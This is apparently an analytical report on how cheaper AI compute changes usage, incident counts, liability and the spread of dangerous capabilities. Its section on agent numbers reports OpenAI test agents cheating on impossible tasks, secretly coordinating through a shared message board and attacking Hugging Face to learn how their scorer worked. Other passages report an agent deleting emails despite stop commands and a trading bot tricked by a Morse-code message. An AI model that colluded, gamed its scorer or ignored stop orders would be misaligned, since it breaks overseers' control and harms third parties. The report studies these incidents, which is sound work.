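In NPR's *The Downside Of Cheaper Gas* (2015), Chi said that a $2 fall in the price of gasoline could lead to about 9,000 road deaths a year in the United States. This figure is an extrapolation. Chi had linked a 20-cent fall in Minnesota to 15 more deaths a year, and the press release in Claims Journal gives exactly ten times as many fatal crashes, 150, for a $2 fall. Minnesota has about one sixtieth of the country's population, so he probably multiplied 150 by 60 to get 9,000.

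The calculation assumes that the effect grows in a straight line from 20 cents to $2 and that the whole country responds like Minnesota. Chi, Quddus and colleagues analysed the Minnesota data by county for 1998 to 2007 in *Gasoline price effects on traffic safety in urban and rural areas*. They found that the price had a stronger effect on rural crashes than on urban ones, which is a reason to doubt the second assumption.

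In Mississippi, Chi and colleagues found no significant effect on fatal crashes overall. They tested four prices for all drivers and for six groups of drivers. Three of the 28 results were significant at the 10 per cent level, about as many as chance alone would produce. But only about 79 drivers were in fatal crashes each month, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

A simulation by Leigh and Geraghty (2008) estimated that a 20 per cent rise in petrol prices lasting a year would prevent about 2,000 road deaths in the United States. If the effect scales linearly and also applies to price falls, a drop from $3.70 a gallon, roughly the price in mid-2014, to $1.70 would cause about 5,400 more deaths. The figure of 9,000 is therefore not absurd, but the simulation can't confirm it because the simulation also depends on assumed responses.

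If crashes take nine months to respond to gasoline prices, most of the effect of the price fall in late 2014 would have come in 2015. Changes in road deaths during 2014 are therefore weak evidence about the effect of cheap gasoline. Tuttle (2016), in *How Cheap Gas Can Be Deadly*, reports that deaths rose by 13 per cent in Oregon that year but fell in several other states, including New York and Missouri. Oregon's deaths in the first seven months of 2015 were 44 per cent higher than a year before, according to Streetsblog USA. That rise fits the lag better, but deaths in a single state can jump for many reasons.

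### Factories and the electric motor

The economic historian Paul David described a much longer lag in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving machinery in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

Factories had been built around a steam engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, with belts running down to the machines. The simplest way to electrify was to replace the engine with a large motor and keep the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put machines in the order that suited the work and stop one without stopping the rest. They could also build lighter factories on a single floor, since the roof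 no longer had to hold up the shafts.

An owner often needed a new building to get those gains, and replacing the old one before it wore out could lose money even if electricity was cheap. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design the new kind of factory.

Motors improved and electricity kept getting cheaper over those forty years, so owners weren't responding to a single price cut, and some may have waited because electrification wasn't yet profitable. David used this history to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by 1990. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like an owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. Rewriting software is usually quicker than building a factory, so AI may spread faster, but firms still have to work out new jobs and responsibilities.

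### A model of gradual adjustment

Economists often describe a lag with the partial-adjustment model. Each month, use closes a fixed share of the gap between its current level and the level it will eventually reach:

$$\ln Q_t - \ln Q_{t-1} = \lambda\,(\ln Q^* - \ln Q_{t-1})$$

Q is use, Q* is its long-run level at the new price, and λ is the share of the gap that closes each month. The logarithms mean that the gap is measured as a ratio. If a single price change starts the process, the elasticity that a researcher would measure after *t* months is:

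$$\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon\,[1-(1-\lambda)^t]$$

Suppose the price of a token halves, the long-run elasticity is 1.5 and λ is 10 per cent. Use will eventually be 2^1.5, or 2.83, times its old level. In the first month it rises by a factor of 2.83^0.1, or 1.11.

| Months after the price halves | Use | Elasticity measured so far | Spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | × 1.11 | 0.15 | × 0.55 |
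| 6 | × 1.63 | 0.70 | × 0.81 |
| 12 | × 2.11 | 1.08 | × 1.05 |
| 24 | × 2.60 | 1.38 | × 1.30 |
| In the end | × 2.83 | 1.50 | × 1.41 |

Spending is below its old level for the first ten months and above it from then on. A researcher who measured spending after six months would therefore conclude that there was no Jevons effect, but would conclude the opposite after two years.

Real responses often don't follow the model's smooth curve. If the long-run elasticity in Illinois is 0.35, as Deryugina and colleagues forecast, a λ of about 4 per cent gives roughly the right elasticity after two years, 0.21, but only about 0.05 for the first six months, when their estimate was 0.08. Households seem to have changed some things quickly, such as thermostat settings, and others slowly, so no single λ fits both. The model's largest monthly change always comes first, so it also can't produce the pattern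 from Mississippi or that of factory electrification, which began slowly and sped up later.

### Fast and slow adoption of AI

New AI models gain users quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, the marketplace used for the AI elasticity estimates. Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro jumped soon after each model's launch and settled within a few weeks, although use of Gemini 2.5 Pro then kept growing at a slower rate.

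OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and the popular apps that Fradkin examined already used several at once, so a new one was just another option. But he studied responses to new models, some better and some cheaper, so his results don't show how fast people respond to price alone. Three months of data also can't show a change that takes years.

Adoption by firms in general looks much slower. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to a little under 10 per cent in August 2025. The Bureau later broadened the question, so newer figures aren't directly comparable.

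Behaviour can follow a price change quickly or slowly, depending on the decision. A developer whose app already sends text to one model can try another in an afternoon. A firm that has never used AI has to find a use for it, choose a supplier and change how people work, and the price of tokens may be a small part of the cost. When such a firm starts using AI, the reason may be a better model rather than a delayed response to price.

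The two sources also measure different things. OpenRouter's data count tokens, so they give most weight to heavy users, while the Census question covers only whether a firm uses AI. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 firms use AI, and each triples its token use after a price cut. Total use triples, but the share of firms using AI is still 5 per cent. A survey that counts firms could not have measured the growth on OpenRouter, where daily use rose from about 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion in the three months that Fradkin studied.

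### What an early study misses

The elasticities of around 1 from OpenRouter mostly reflect switching between sellers or products, so they are of little use for predicting how firms that redesign their work over several years will respond. Nobody knows whether AI customers respond like Illinois households, but if they do, their response after two years would be about three times as large as in the first six months.

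Waiting longer makes the effect of price harder to isolate. In the model above, 90 per cent of the adjustment takes about 22 months, and AI models change a great deal in that time. A researcher therefore needs a comparison group that keeps paying the old price. A provider could create one by giving a random group of customers a lasting discount on an unchanged model. Customers would have to know that the discount would last, because few firms will redesign their software for an offer that ends in a month.

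A lag also means that harm can keep rising after prices stop falling. Suppose the price of tokens falls steadily to a quarter of its old level over two years and then stays there, with the same elasticity of 1.5 and the same monthly share of 10 per cent. When the price stops falling, use is 3.9 times its old level and still rising towards 8 times. If the average harm per run stays the same and runs grow in line with tokens, total harm will double after the last price cut. People may learn to use AI more safely in the meantime, which would reduce the increase.

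The order in which people respond could also affect harm. In Mississippi, the youngest drivers responded fastest, and they have more crashes than other drivers. Fraudsters can switch to a cheaper model without the legal approval a hospital needs. If careless or malicious users generally move faster, AI will look more harmful per run in the first months after a price cut than it will be once slower users arrive.

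Compute use can keep growing while prices rise. When chip rents went up in 2026, many firms were probably still adjusting to the much lower token prices of the previous two years. An analyst who compared each month's rents with the same month's use could wrongly conclude that higher rents increase demand for compute.

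## Which AI activities become worth running, and has harm grown with them?

Cheaper compute makes the biggest difference to activities whose main cost is compute, many of which nobody reviews. Recorded AI incidents rose by 55 per cent in 2025, but the records don't show whether harm per use rose or fell, or how much of the increase was due to lower prices.

### The threshold rule

People run an AI activity when they expect it to be worth more to them than it costs:

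$$V > c + k$$

*V* is the expected value to the operator, *c* is the cost of compute, and *k* is every other cost, including labour, setup and any liability the operator expects. If the activity succeeds only some of the time, *V* is the value of a success multiplied by the chance of success. The break-even value is *c + k*. The table shows how it changes when *c* falls from $1.00 to $0.10 per run.

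| Other costs per run | Break-even value before | Break-even value after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.05 | $1.05 | $0.15 | −86% |
| $5.00 | $6.00 | $5.10 | −15% |

The break-even value falls by 90 cents in both cases, from $1.05 to $0.15 when other costs are $0.05 and from $6.00 to $5.10 when they are $5.00. In the first case, anything worth between $0.15 and $1.05 becomes worth running, and there may be a great many such uses. Suppose the number of activities worth at least a given amount halves whenever that amount doubles. The number worth running then becomes seven times as large in the first case but grows by only 18 per cent in the second. Nobody knows how the values of real activities are distributed, so these two figures are only illustrations.

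The price of compute matters most for activities in which software starts the run and uses the result without human help, such as tagging photographs, moderating comments or probing websites for known weaknesses. It matters much less for medical diagnosis and legal work because people have to take part. Price cuts also matter less as compute gets cheaper. If a run has $0.05 of other costs, a further cut in its compute cost from $0.01 to $0.001 lowers the break-even value by only 15 per cent.

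Some fraud still has high labour costs. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that used voice-changing software, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. The group allegedly took at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people, or about $1,400 each. It had separate teams for finding victims, dealing with new ones and returning to old ones. Cheaper compute would have saved the group very little. A model good enough to replace those teams would remove most of the labour cost, and the price of compute would then matter much more.

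### How the mix of uses changes

#### More attempts at each task

When attempts get cheaper, people can afford to try tasks at which the system usually fails. If a success is worth $20 and there are no other costs, a $1.00 attempt is worth making when the chance of success is above 5 per cent. At $0.10, a chance above 0.5 per cent is enough. At that lower price, an operator whose system succeeds 1 per cent of the time would spend $10 per success on average and get about 99 failures with it. Those failures are harmless if the system is drafting text, but they might do harm if it is changing a live database.

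When a system makes many attempts at a task, someone has to identify the ones that succeeded. Suppose an automatic test passes every correct answer and 2 per cent of wrong ones. If the system is right half the time, 1,000 attempts produce about 510 passes, of which 10 are wrong. If it is right only 1 per cent of the time, the same test produces about 30 passes, and a human reviewer has to throw out 20 of them. An attacker trying to break into an account doesn't have this problem, because a successful login shows that the attempt worked.

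#### Longer runs and more agents at once

If each step of a run has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious mistake, a run of 100 steps has a 10 per cent chance of at least one, and a run of 1,000 steps has a 63 per cent chance. Operators can lower the chance per step by using some of the extra compute to have the model check its own work. A person needs a long time to read the record of 1,000 steps, and a reviewer who looks only at the finished product won't notice if the agent deleted a backup along the way. Longer runs also help attackers, since breaking into a network and stealing from it takes many steps in the right order.

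Running many agents on one task creates a different problem for reviewers. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, divide the cost of checking a task into two parts:

$$\text{checking cost} = b\,k^{\gamma} + d\,q\,k^{2}$$

In this formula, *k* is the number of agents, not other costs as above. The term with *b* covers checks on each agent's own work. If γ is below 1, this cost grows more slowly than the number of agents because the operator can reuse the same tests. The term with *d* covers checks that the agents' results fit together. It grows with the square of *k* because every pair of agents could conflict. The share of agents whose work depends on that of others is *q*.

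For example, if γ is 0.5, *b* is $1 and *dq* is half a cent, checking costs about $3.70 for 10 agents and $60 for 100, so ten times as many agents cost about 16 times as much to check. The square is a worst case, as Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge, and checking only a sample of the pairs would cost less. But if agents get cheaper and checking doesn't, operators will be tempted to add agents and leave the connections between them unchecked.

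#### Agents left running

An agent that checks a mailbox once a minute runs 1,440 times a day. At one cent per run, it costs about $5,300 a year, which few people would pay. At a tenth of a cent, it costs about $530, which many small businesses might pay.

Most of these runs find nothing to do, so the average chance of harm per run is probably low. The danger comes from giving an agent permanent access to someone's accounts, including when nobody is watching. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails despite her commands to stop. It also lists a trading bot that someone reportedly tricked into transferring $200,000 in crypto tokens by sending it a message in Morse code. People can try to misuse an always-on agent at any time. Attackers can also leave their own agents running, for instance to watch for newly published software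 flaws.

#### Low-value uses in bulk

A reviewer who earns $30 an hour and spends one minute on each output costs $0.50 per output. If compute costs $0.10 per output and other costs are $0.05, this review raises the break-even value from $0.15 to $0.65. An activity worth between those two amounts is profitable only if some outputs go unreviewed. Operators can instead review one output in 100, which adds only half a cent per output on average and would probably reveal a common error, though not a rare one.

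A mistake in such a system may affect thousands of people, each only slightly, before anyone corrects it. In July 2026, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images.

Small frauds become worthwhile as well. In two cases Atherton lists, scammers reportedly sent dog owners in Florida AI-generated pictures of their missing pets and asked for money to pay a vet. Unlike email spammers, these scammers had to make a separate picture for each family, so the cost of generating it could have affected whether the fraud was profitable. They also had to find the owners and collect the money, and AI may not have made either cheaper.

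### Does liability keep consequential actions expensive?

Klein and Wieczorek argue that cheap compute won't make important actions cheap, because the operator still has to pay for mistakes. They write the marginal cost of an action *a* as:

$$MC(a) = C_{\text{compute}}(a) + \mathbb{E}[r(a)\cdot p(a)]$$

The expected liability for each action is *p* × *r*, where *p* is the probability of an error and *r* is what an error would cost the operator. If an agent that signs contracts makes one mistake in 1,000, and each mistake costs $50,000, the expected liability is $50 per contract. Cutting the compute cost per contract from $1.00 to $0.10 then lowers the total cost from $51.00 to $50.10, a drop of less than 2 per cent. Klein and Wieczorek compare expected liability to an insurance premium and call it a permanent floor.

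If better models or more automatic checking cut the error rate to one in 10,000, expected liability falls to $5, which lowers the floor. Klein and Wieczorek present no data on what firms pay for their agents' mistakes, and they founded a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents. Their basic point is sound for a firm that has to pay for all the damage it causes, but many operators pay for only part of it.

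The next table keeps the expected damage at $50 per action and changes the share that the operator bears.

| Share of damage borne by the operator | Cost with compute at $1.00 | Cost with compute at $0.10 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $51.00 | $50.10 | −2% |
| 10% | $6.00 | $5.10 | −15% |
| 1% | $1.50 | $0.60 | −60% |
| None | $1.00 | $0.10 | −90% |

An operator who bears 1 per cent of the damage will now run actions worth as little as $0.60 to them, even though each action causes $50 of expected damage. Cheaper compute therefore increases harmful activity most where operators bear the smallest share of the damage.

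A company with $100,000 in assets can't pay more than 1 per cent of a $10 million loss, however strict the law is. Klein and Wieczorek expect some firms to specialise in accepting liability for what agents do, with far fewer staff than it would take to do the agents' work. These firms would keep the floor in place only if they had enough money or insurance to cover a large loss.

Fraudsters bear none of their victims' losses, so the risk of punishment is the closest thing they have to a minimum cost per message. If a punishment is equivalent to losing $200,000 and follows one message in ten million, it adds two cents to the expected cost of each message. That amount depends on how often the police catch fraudsters, not on how much the victims lose.

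Operators who do face the consequences of errors can also underestimate the risk. Lawyers risk fines and damage to their reputations if they cite cases that don't exist, and looking up a citation takes minutes. Yet Atherton lists several incidents in which courts sanctioned lawyers over false citations, and the large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed a bankruptcy motion with AI-generated errors. Expected liability deters careless use only if people know roughly how often the system is wrong.

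Some harm falls on people who had no part in the activity. In late October 2026, agents run by Trajectory Labs, an AI safety testing company, attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. According to Epoch's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the first of three such events happened without Epoch's approval or any notice.

### What the incident records show

The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each submission before adding it, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly total was below 100 until 2022. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, put the growth in reports at 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, so the 55 per cent rise in 2025 was only slightly faster.

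The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly figure up to then, and the six-month average was 326. By mid-September 2026, it contained about 17,600 incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet, and the monitor applies the term broadly. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September, it recorded their warnings as hazards.

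Organisations' own reports show less change. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, 8 per cent of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent. More AI use by the same organisations or better record-keeping could explain the rise.

#### Fraud and cyber misuse

Of the 148 incidents the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, Atherton places 27 under scams, impersonation and fraud, and 11 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The second group includes accidents as well as attacks. Google alleged that a group used its Gemini models to create websites for text-message scams. Other entries describe a ransomware operation reportedly driven by a language model, and an attacker who reportedly used AI to break into a cloud account for extortion.

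One reportedly AI-powered platform served scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds. A scam operation in Myanmar reportedly used an AI platform alongside the forced labour of a trafficked worker, so AI had not removed that operation's need for people.

These cases are good evidence that criminals use AI, but Atherton warns against using the size of each group to measure how often such harm happens. Many frauds never reach the news, and victims may not know AI was involved. The cases also don't show whether any of the criminals would have stopped if tokens had cost ten times as much.

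### Why a count is not a rate

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{uses} \times \text{harmful events per use} \times \text{share recorded}$$

Lower prices can increase the number of uses and change what AI is used for. Better models can do both, and can also change the share of harms that gets recorded, for example by making fakes so convincing that fewer people notice them. That share depends mostly on journalists and editors.

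Editors clearly influence the AI Incident Database's counts. The database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup*, and 148 between May and July. But only about a third of incidents 1471 to 1592, which make up most of the later batch, are dated to those three months, and others date back as far as 2020. The later batch also includes many incidents from Kosovo because Atherton noticed some manipulated election videos there and then searched older local news for more.

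Cheaper compute can raise the number of recorded incidents even if harm stays the same, because it makes incidents cheaper to find and classify. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to classify incidents because human review is becoming impractical at the current volume.

#### A rough calculation

Dividing incidents by use can reverse the picture. In Bain's figures, token use grew to 5.5 times its earlier level between December 2024 and December 2025, while the AI Incident Database's yearly count grew to 1.55 times. Incidents per token therefore fell by about 72 per cent. But the average run probably also used more tokens, and the result depends on how many more:

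| Growth in tokens per run | Growth in runs | Change in incidents per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | × 5.5 | −72% |
| × 2 | × 2.75 | −44% |
| × 4 | × 1.4 | +13% |

Even the direction of the change is uncertain. Dividing incidents by tokens is also crude because many incidents have nothing to do with token use. Atherton puts 18 of the 148 incidents under robotics and other physical systems, many of them crashes and other mishaps involving robotaxis. A useful rate would divide one type of harm by the amount of the activity that can lead to it, such as voice-cloning frauds per million minutes of cloned speech.

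The available usage data don't separate harmful use from harmless use. Aubakirova and colleagues report heavy use of OpenRouter for programming and role-play, and a rise in multi-step use by agents. Their categories are based on about 0.25 per cent of prompts, from customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount. Fraudsters have good reason to decline that offer, so the sample may underrepresent them. The categorising software also reads only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, and it sorts prompts by topic, not by whether the user means harm.

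The OECD monitor shows that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share can fall even when the number of incidents rises. If AI news triples while incidents double, for example, the share falls by a third. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD paper, sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, so a theme's share can also fall while its number of incidents grows.

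Incidents also vary greatly in size. In the AI Incident Database, the romance scam in Taiwan, with its 20,000 alleged victims, is one incident, and so is a graduation ceremony in Arizona at which an AI system reportedly skipped some students' names. If fraudsters used cheaper compute to reach ten times as many victims in each operation, the number of incidents might not change.

### How harm can depend on the number of agents

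In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers examine what happened, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI systems can exploit known software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and many of these began looking for a way to cheat. The agents were allowed to install software from a shared storage system, which didn't keep its users' activity separate. One agent used it to set up a message board, and more than 50 others found the board within a few hours.

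About 1,200 agents eventually took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that could be traced to that coordinator.

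Adding more agents can raise the chance of harm per agent, because once one agent finds a way to communicate, the others can use it. Suppose each agent has a one in 20,000 chance of setting up a message board. Ten agents have a 0.05 per cent chance of producing at least one board, whereas 20,000 agents have a 63 per cent chance. Ten agents sharing a board can also do less than 1,200 can. A test with ten agents would be a good guide to a much larger deployment if harm grew only in proportion to the number of runs, but in this case it would probably have shown nothing unusual.

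The incident was also hard to review. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The main material included about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Few organisations could afford such a review for every large run.

METR's report does not test the effect of price. OpenAI was running its own models and might have started just as many agents if compute had cost twice as much. Impossible tasks, weak isolation and an unusually persistent model all contributed, so the investigation can't show how much the number of agents mattered by itself. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the test in a sealed environment with, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents.

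Price could still matter for other operators. If running an agent for several days costs $100, running a thousand costs $100,000. At $10 each, the total is $10,000. A small company could pay that but might not have the staff to notice an unexpected message board.

### What a test of price would need

None of these counts, surveys and investigations isolates the effect of price on harm. The incident records don't include what the operator paid for compute. Comparing the records with average token prices wouldn't help much either, because models improved as prices fell.

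A provider could give randomly chosen customers a discount, then compare their use and confirmed abuse with those of customers who pay the normal price. OpenAI, which cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, could check whether abuse of Luna then rose faster than abuse of models whose prices stayed the same, although some abusers may have switched to Luna from those models.

Either test needs a lot of data because abuse is rare. If one account in 10,000 is abusive, a provider would need about four million accounts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent rise in that rate. Only the largest providers have that many customers. They would also have to count victims or losses where possible, because a cheaper model might lead the same abusers to send more messages without increasing the number of abusive accounts.

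## Who gains access to dangerous capabilities as costs fall?

The best-funded developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, and falling costs let others reach it later. A small developer might need two or three years before it could afford to train a comparable model, but anyone can use one as soon as another developer publishes the weights. In 2026, most estimates put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. But having a model does not by itself enable someone to do harm with it. In a 2025 laboratory trial, beginners with access to AI models completed a set of virus-related tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet.

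### The access effect and the performance effect

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) describes two effects that would follow if AI systems could learn from less data. More people could reach any given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone could get higher performance from the data they already had (the performance effect).

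Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied the same reasoning to money spent on training. The paper, which Pilz and colleagues also published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on AI in 2025, treats training as two conversions. An investment *i* buys a number of operations *b*, and training turns those operations into performance *p*:

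$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)$$

Here *f_h* stands for how much computing a dollar buys, and *f_a* for how well the training methods use it. Together they make up *f_c*, which Pilz and colleagues call compute efficiency. Both parts improve over time, so the same investment gives higher performance next year than this year:

$$f_c^{\,t+1}(i) > f_c^{\,t}(i)$$

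On a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, cheaper training shifts the whole curve up and to the left. The leftward shift is the access effect, which means a given level of performance costs less. The upward shift is the performance effect, which means a given investment achieves more. Both effects come from the same improvement, so cheaper training normally helps leading developers as well as those behind them.

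In this framework, performance means something measurable, such as how often a model predicts the next word correctly. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as finding a flaw in a program. Performance tends to rise smoothly, but a capability can appear abruptly once performance passes a certain level. A modest gain in efficiency can therefore give a developer a capability it didn't have before.

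The image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021 is an example of the access effect. Training costs have also fallen for larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

### How a capability reaches smaller developers

Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups of developers. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, can also spend a lot but don't try to lead. Individuals, academics and small collaborations have very limited budgets. At first, nobody can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investors reach it, then the secondary actors, and finally the individuals.

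A worked example gives a sense of the delays. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today. Computing per dollar improves 1.49 times a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for chips bought from 2023 to 2025, and better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of either 3 or 6 a year. The cost then falls by a factor of 4.47 or 8.94 a year. A developer with a budget of *B* dollars can afford the capability after *t* years:

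$$t = \frac{\ln(100{,}000{,}000 / B)}{\ln(\text{hardware gain} \times \text{algorithm gain})}$$

| Training budget | Wait if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Wait if algorithms improve 6-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | None | None |
| $10 million | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| $1 million | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| $10,000 | 6.2 years | 4.2 years |

By the time the developer with $1 million reaches the leader's original capability, the leader has moved well ahead. Its unchanged $100 million now buys 100 times as much effective compute, an amount that would have cost $10 billion at the start. If algorithms improve threefold a year, cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 3.4 in this gain and better algorithms for a factor of about 29.

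All of these inputs are uncertain. Small developers usually rent chips, and rents rose in 2026. If higher rents cancelled out all the improvement in hardware, the developer with $1 million would wait 4.2 years instead of 3.1. If algorithms improved 16-fold a year, the low end of the range Scher estimated at MIRI, the wait would be about 1.5 years. The calculation also assumes that every developer learns about better methods at the same time and has the staff and data to use them.

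### When leaders keep their advantage

The leader in this example always has 100 times as much compute as the small developer because neither budget changes. But Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest investors doubled their spending on training compute every two years. At that rate, the leader would be spending about $290 million by the end of the 3.1-year wait.

Leading developers also keep many of their discoveries secret. OpenAI published details of the design, data and methods behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Google and Amazon probably get their own chips more cheaply than outside customers. Developers without access to these discoveries or cheaper chips would have to wait longer than the table suggests.

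An advantage in compute doesn't always give a useful advantage in performance. Suppose a model's error rate halves each time effective compute rises tenfold. At first, the leader gets 8 per cent of questions wrong, and a developer with a hundredth of the compute gets 32 per cent wrong. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency for both, the rates are 2 and 8 per cent. After another, they are 0.5 and 2 per cent, so the gap has shrunk from 24 percentage points to 1.5.

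For some uses, that remaining gap wouldn't matter. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and hardly anyone benefits from further progress. Pilz and colleagues call such a limit a performance ceiling. As leading developers approach it, they gain little from greater efficiency, while cheaper training helps other developers catch up.

For long tasks, the same gap could still be decisive. If a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a model with an error rate of 0.5 per cent per step succeeds 61 per cent of the time, while a model with an error rate of 2 per cent succeeds 13 per cent of the time. A small advantage can also matter a lot when people compete directly, as in financial trading. Tucker and colleagues add that some firms gain more than others from the same improvement. For example, a 5 per cent rise in user engagement earns more for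 a company that already has a billion users.

Whether criminals need the best models depends on how much a better model would help with the particular crime. Once a fraudulent message is good enough to fool its target, a better model adds little. But breaking into a well-defended network is a long task with many chances to fail, so access to a leading model could make a large difference.

### Why discovery and spread need different responses

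When a dangerous capability first appears, only a few developers can produce it. A government can identify them, require them to test their models and ask them to share what they find. Pilz and colleagues therefore want closer scrutiny of the largest investors.

This approach can miss dangers. Developers don't always discover everything their models can do, and users may find a capability only after release. Specialised models can also be dangerous without much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth as much training compute as GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

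Once many people have a dangerous capability, good decisions by leading developers no longer prevent its misuse. If a leading developer finds its new model uncontrollable and decides not to deploy it, others will still be able to afford a similar model a few years later, and one of them may be less careful. A voluntary pause has the same weakness because it works only while few developers have the capability and all of them agree to pause.

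The later responses have to work no matter who has the model. They include repairing vulnerable software and checking orders for synthetic DNA, so that a person who knows how to make a pathogen still can't get the materials. Such measures take time to set up, which is why Pilz and colleagues emphasize the period between discovery and spread. In the example above, that period lasts two or three years for the developer with $1 million, but it ends much sooner if someone publishes or steals the weights.

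### Training a model or running a published one

The waiting times in the table apply only to developers who train their own models. Someone who downloads a published model pays only to run it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, includes a test in which a model tries to break into a simulated company network using up to 100 million tokens. A full run cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. By comparison, DeepSeek's older V3 model cost about $5.4 million to train. Publishing a model therefore spares everyone a training cost of millions of dollars on the same day, whereas cheaper training gives developers access gradually, starting with those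 that have the largest budgets.

Customers of a closed model also avoid the training cost, but the provider can monitor them and close their accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks in AISI's tests, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times, without needing to undo the training.

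The largest open-weight models don't fit on a laptop. DeepSeek-V3's parameters, for example, take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Users without suitable hardware can rent a server. In late November 2026, one with eight B300 chips cost about $58 an hour.

### How far open-weight models are behind

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, using an index that combines many tests of general capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) made a similar comparison in December. AISI looked only at cyber tasks, as did Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

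| Source | What it measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | General capability | The best available from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

For each day, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. They used a lenient test, counting the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated samples of the test scores. By this test, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months. The average lag rose to six months when they required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

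The true lag may be even longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost half, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. But private testers often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is.

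On AISI's 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On AISI's simulated networks, it got only about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI has more confidence in the short-task result because it has only a few simulated networks. Its internal tests in 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed.

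#### Why a short lag can hide a large gap

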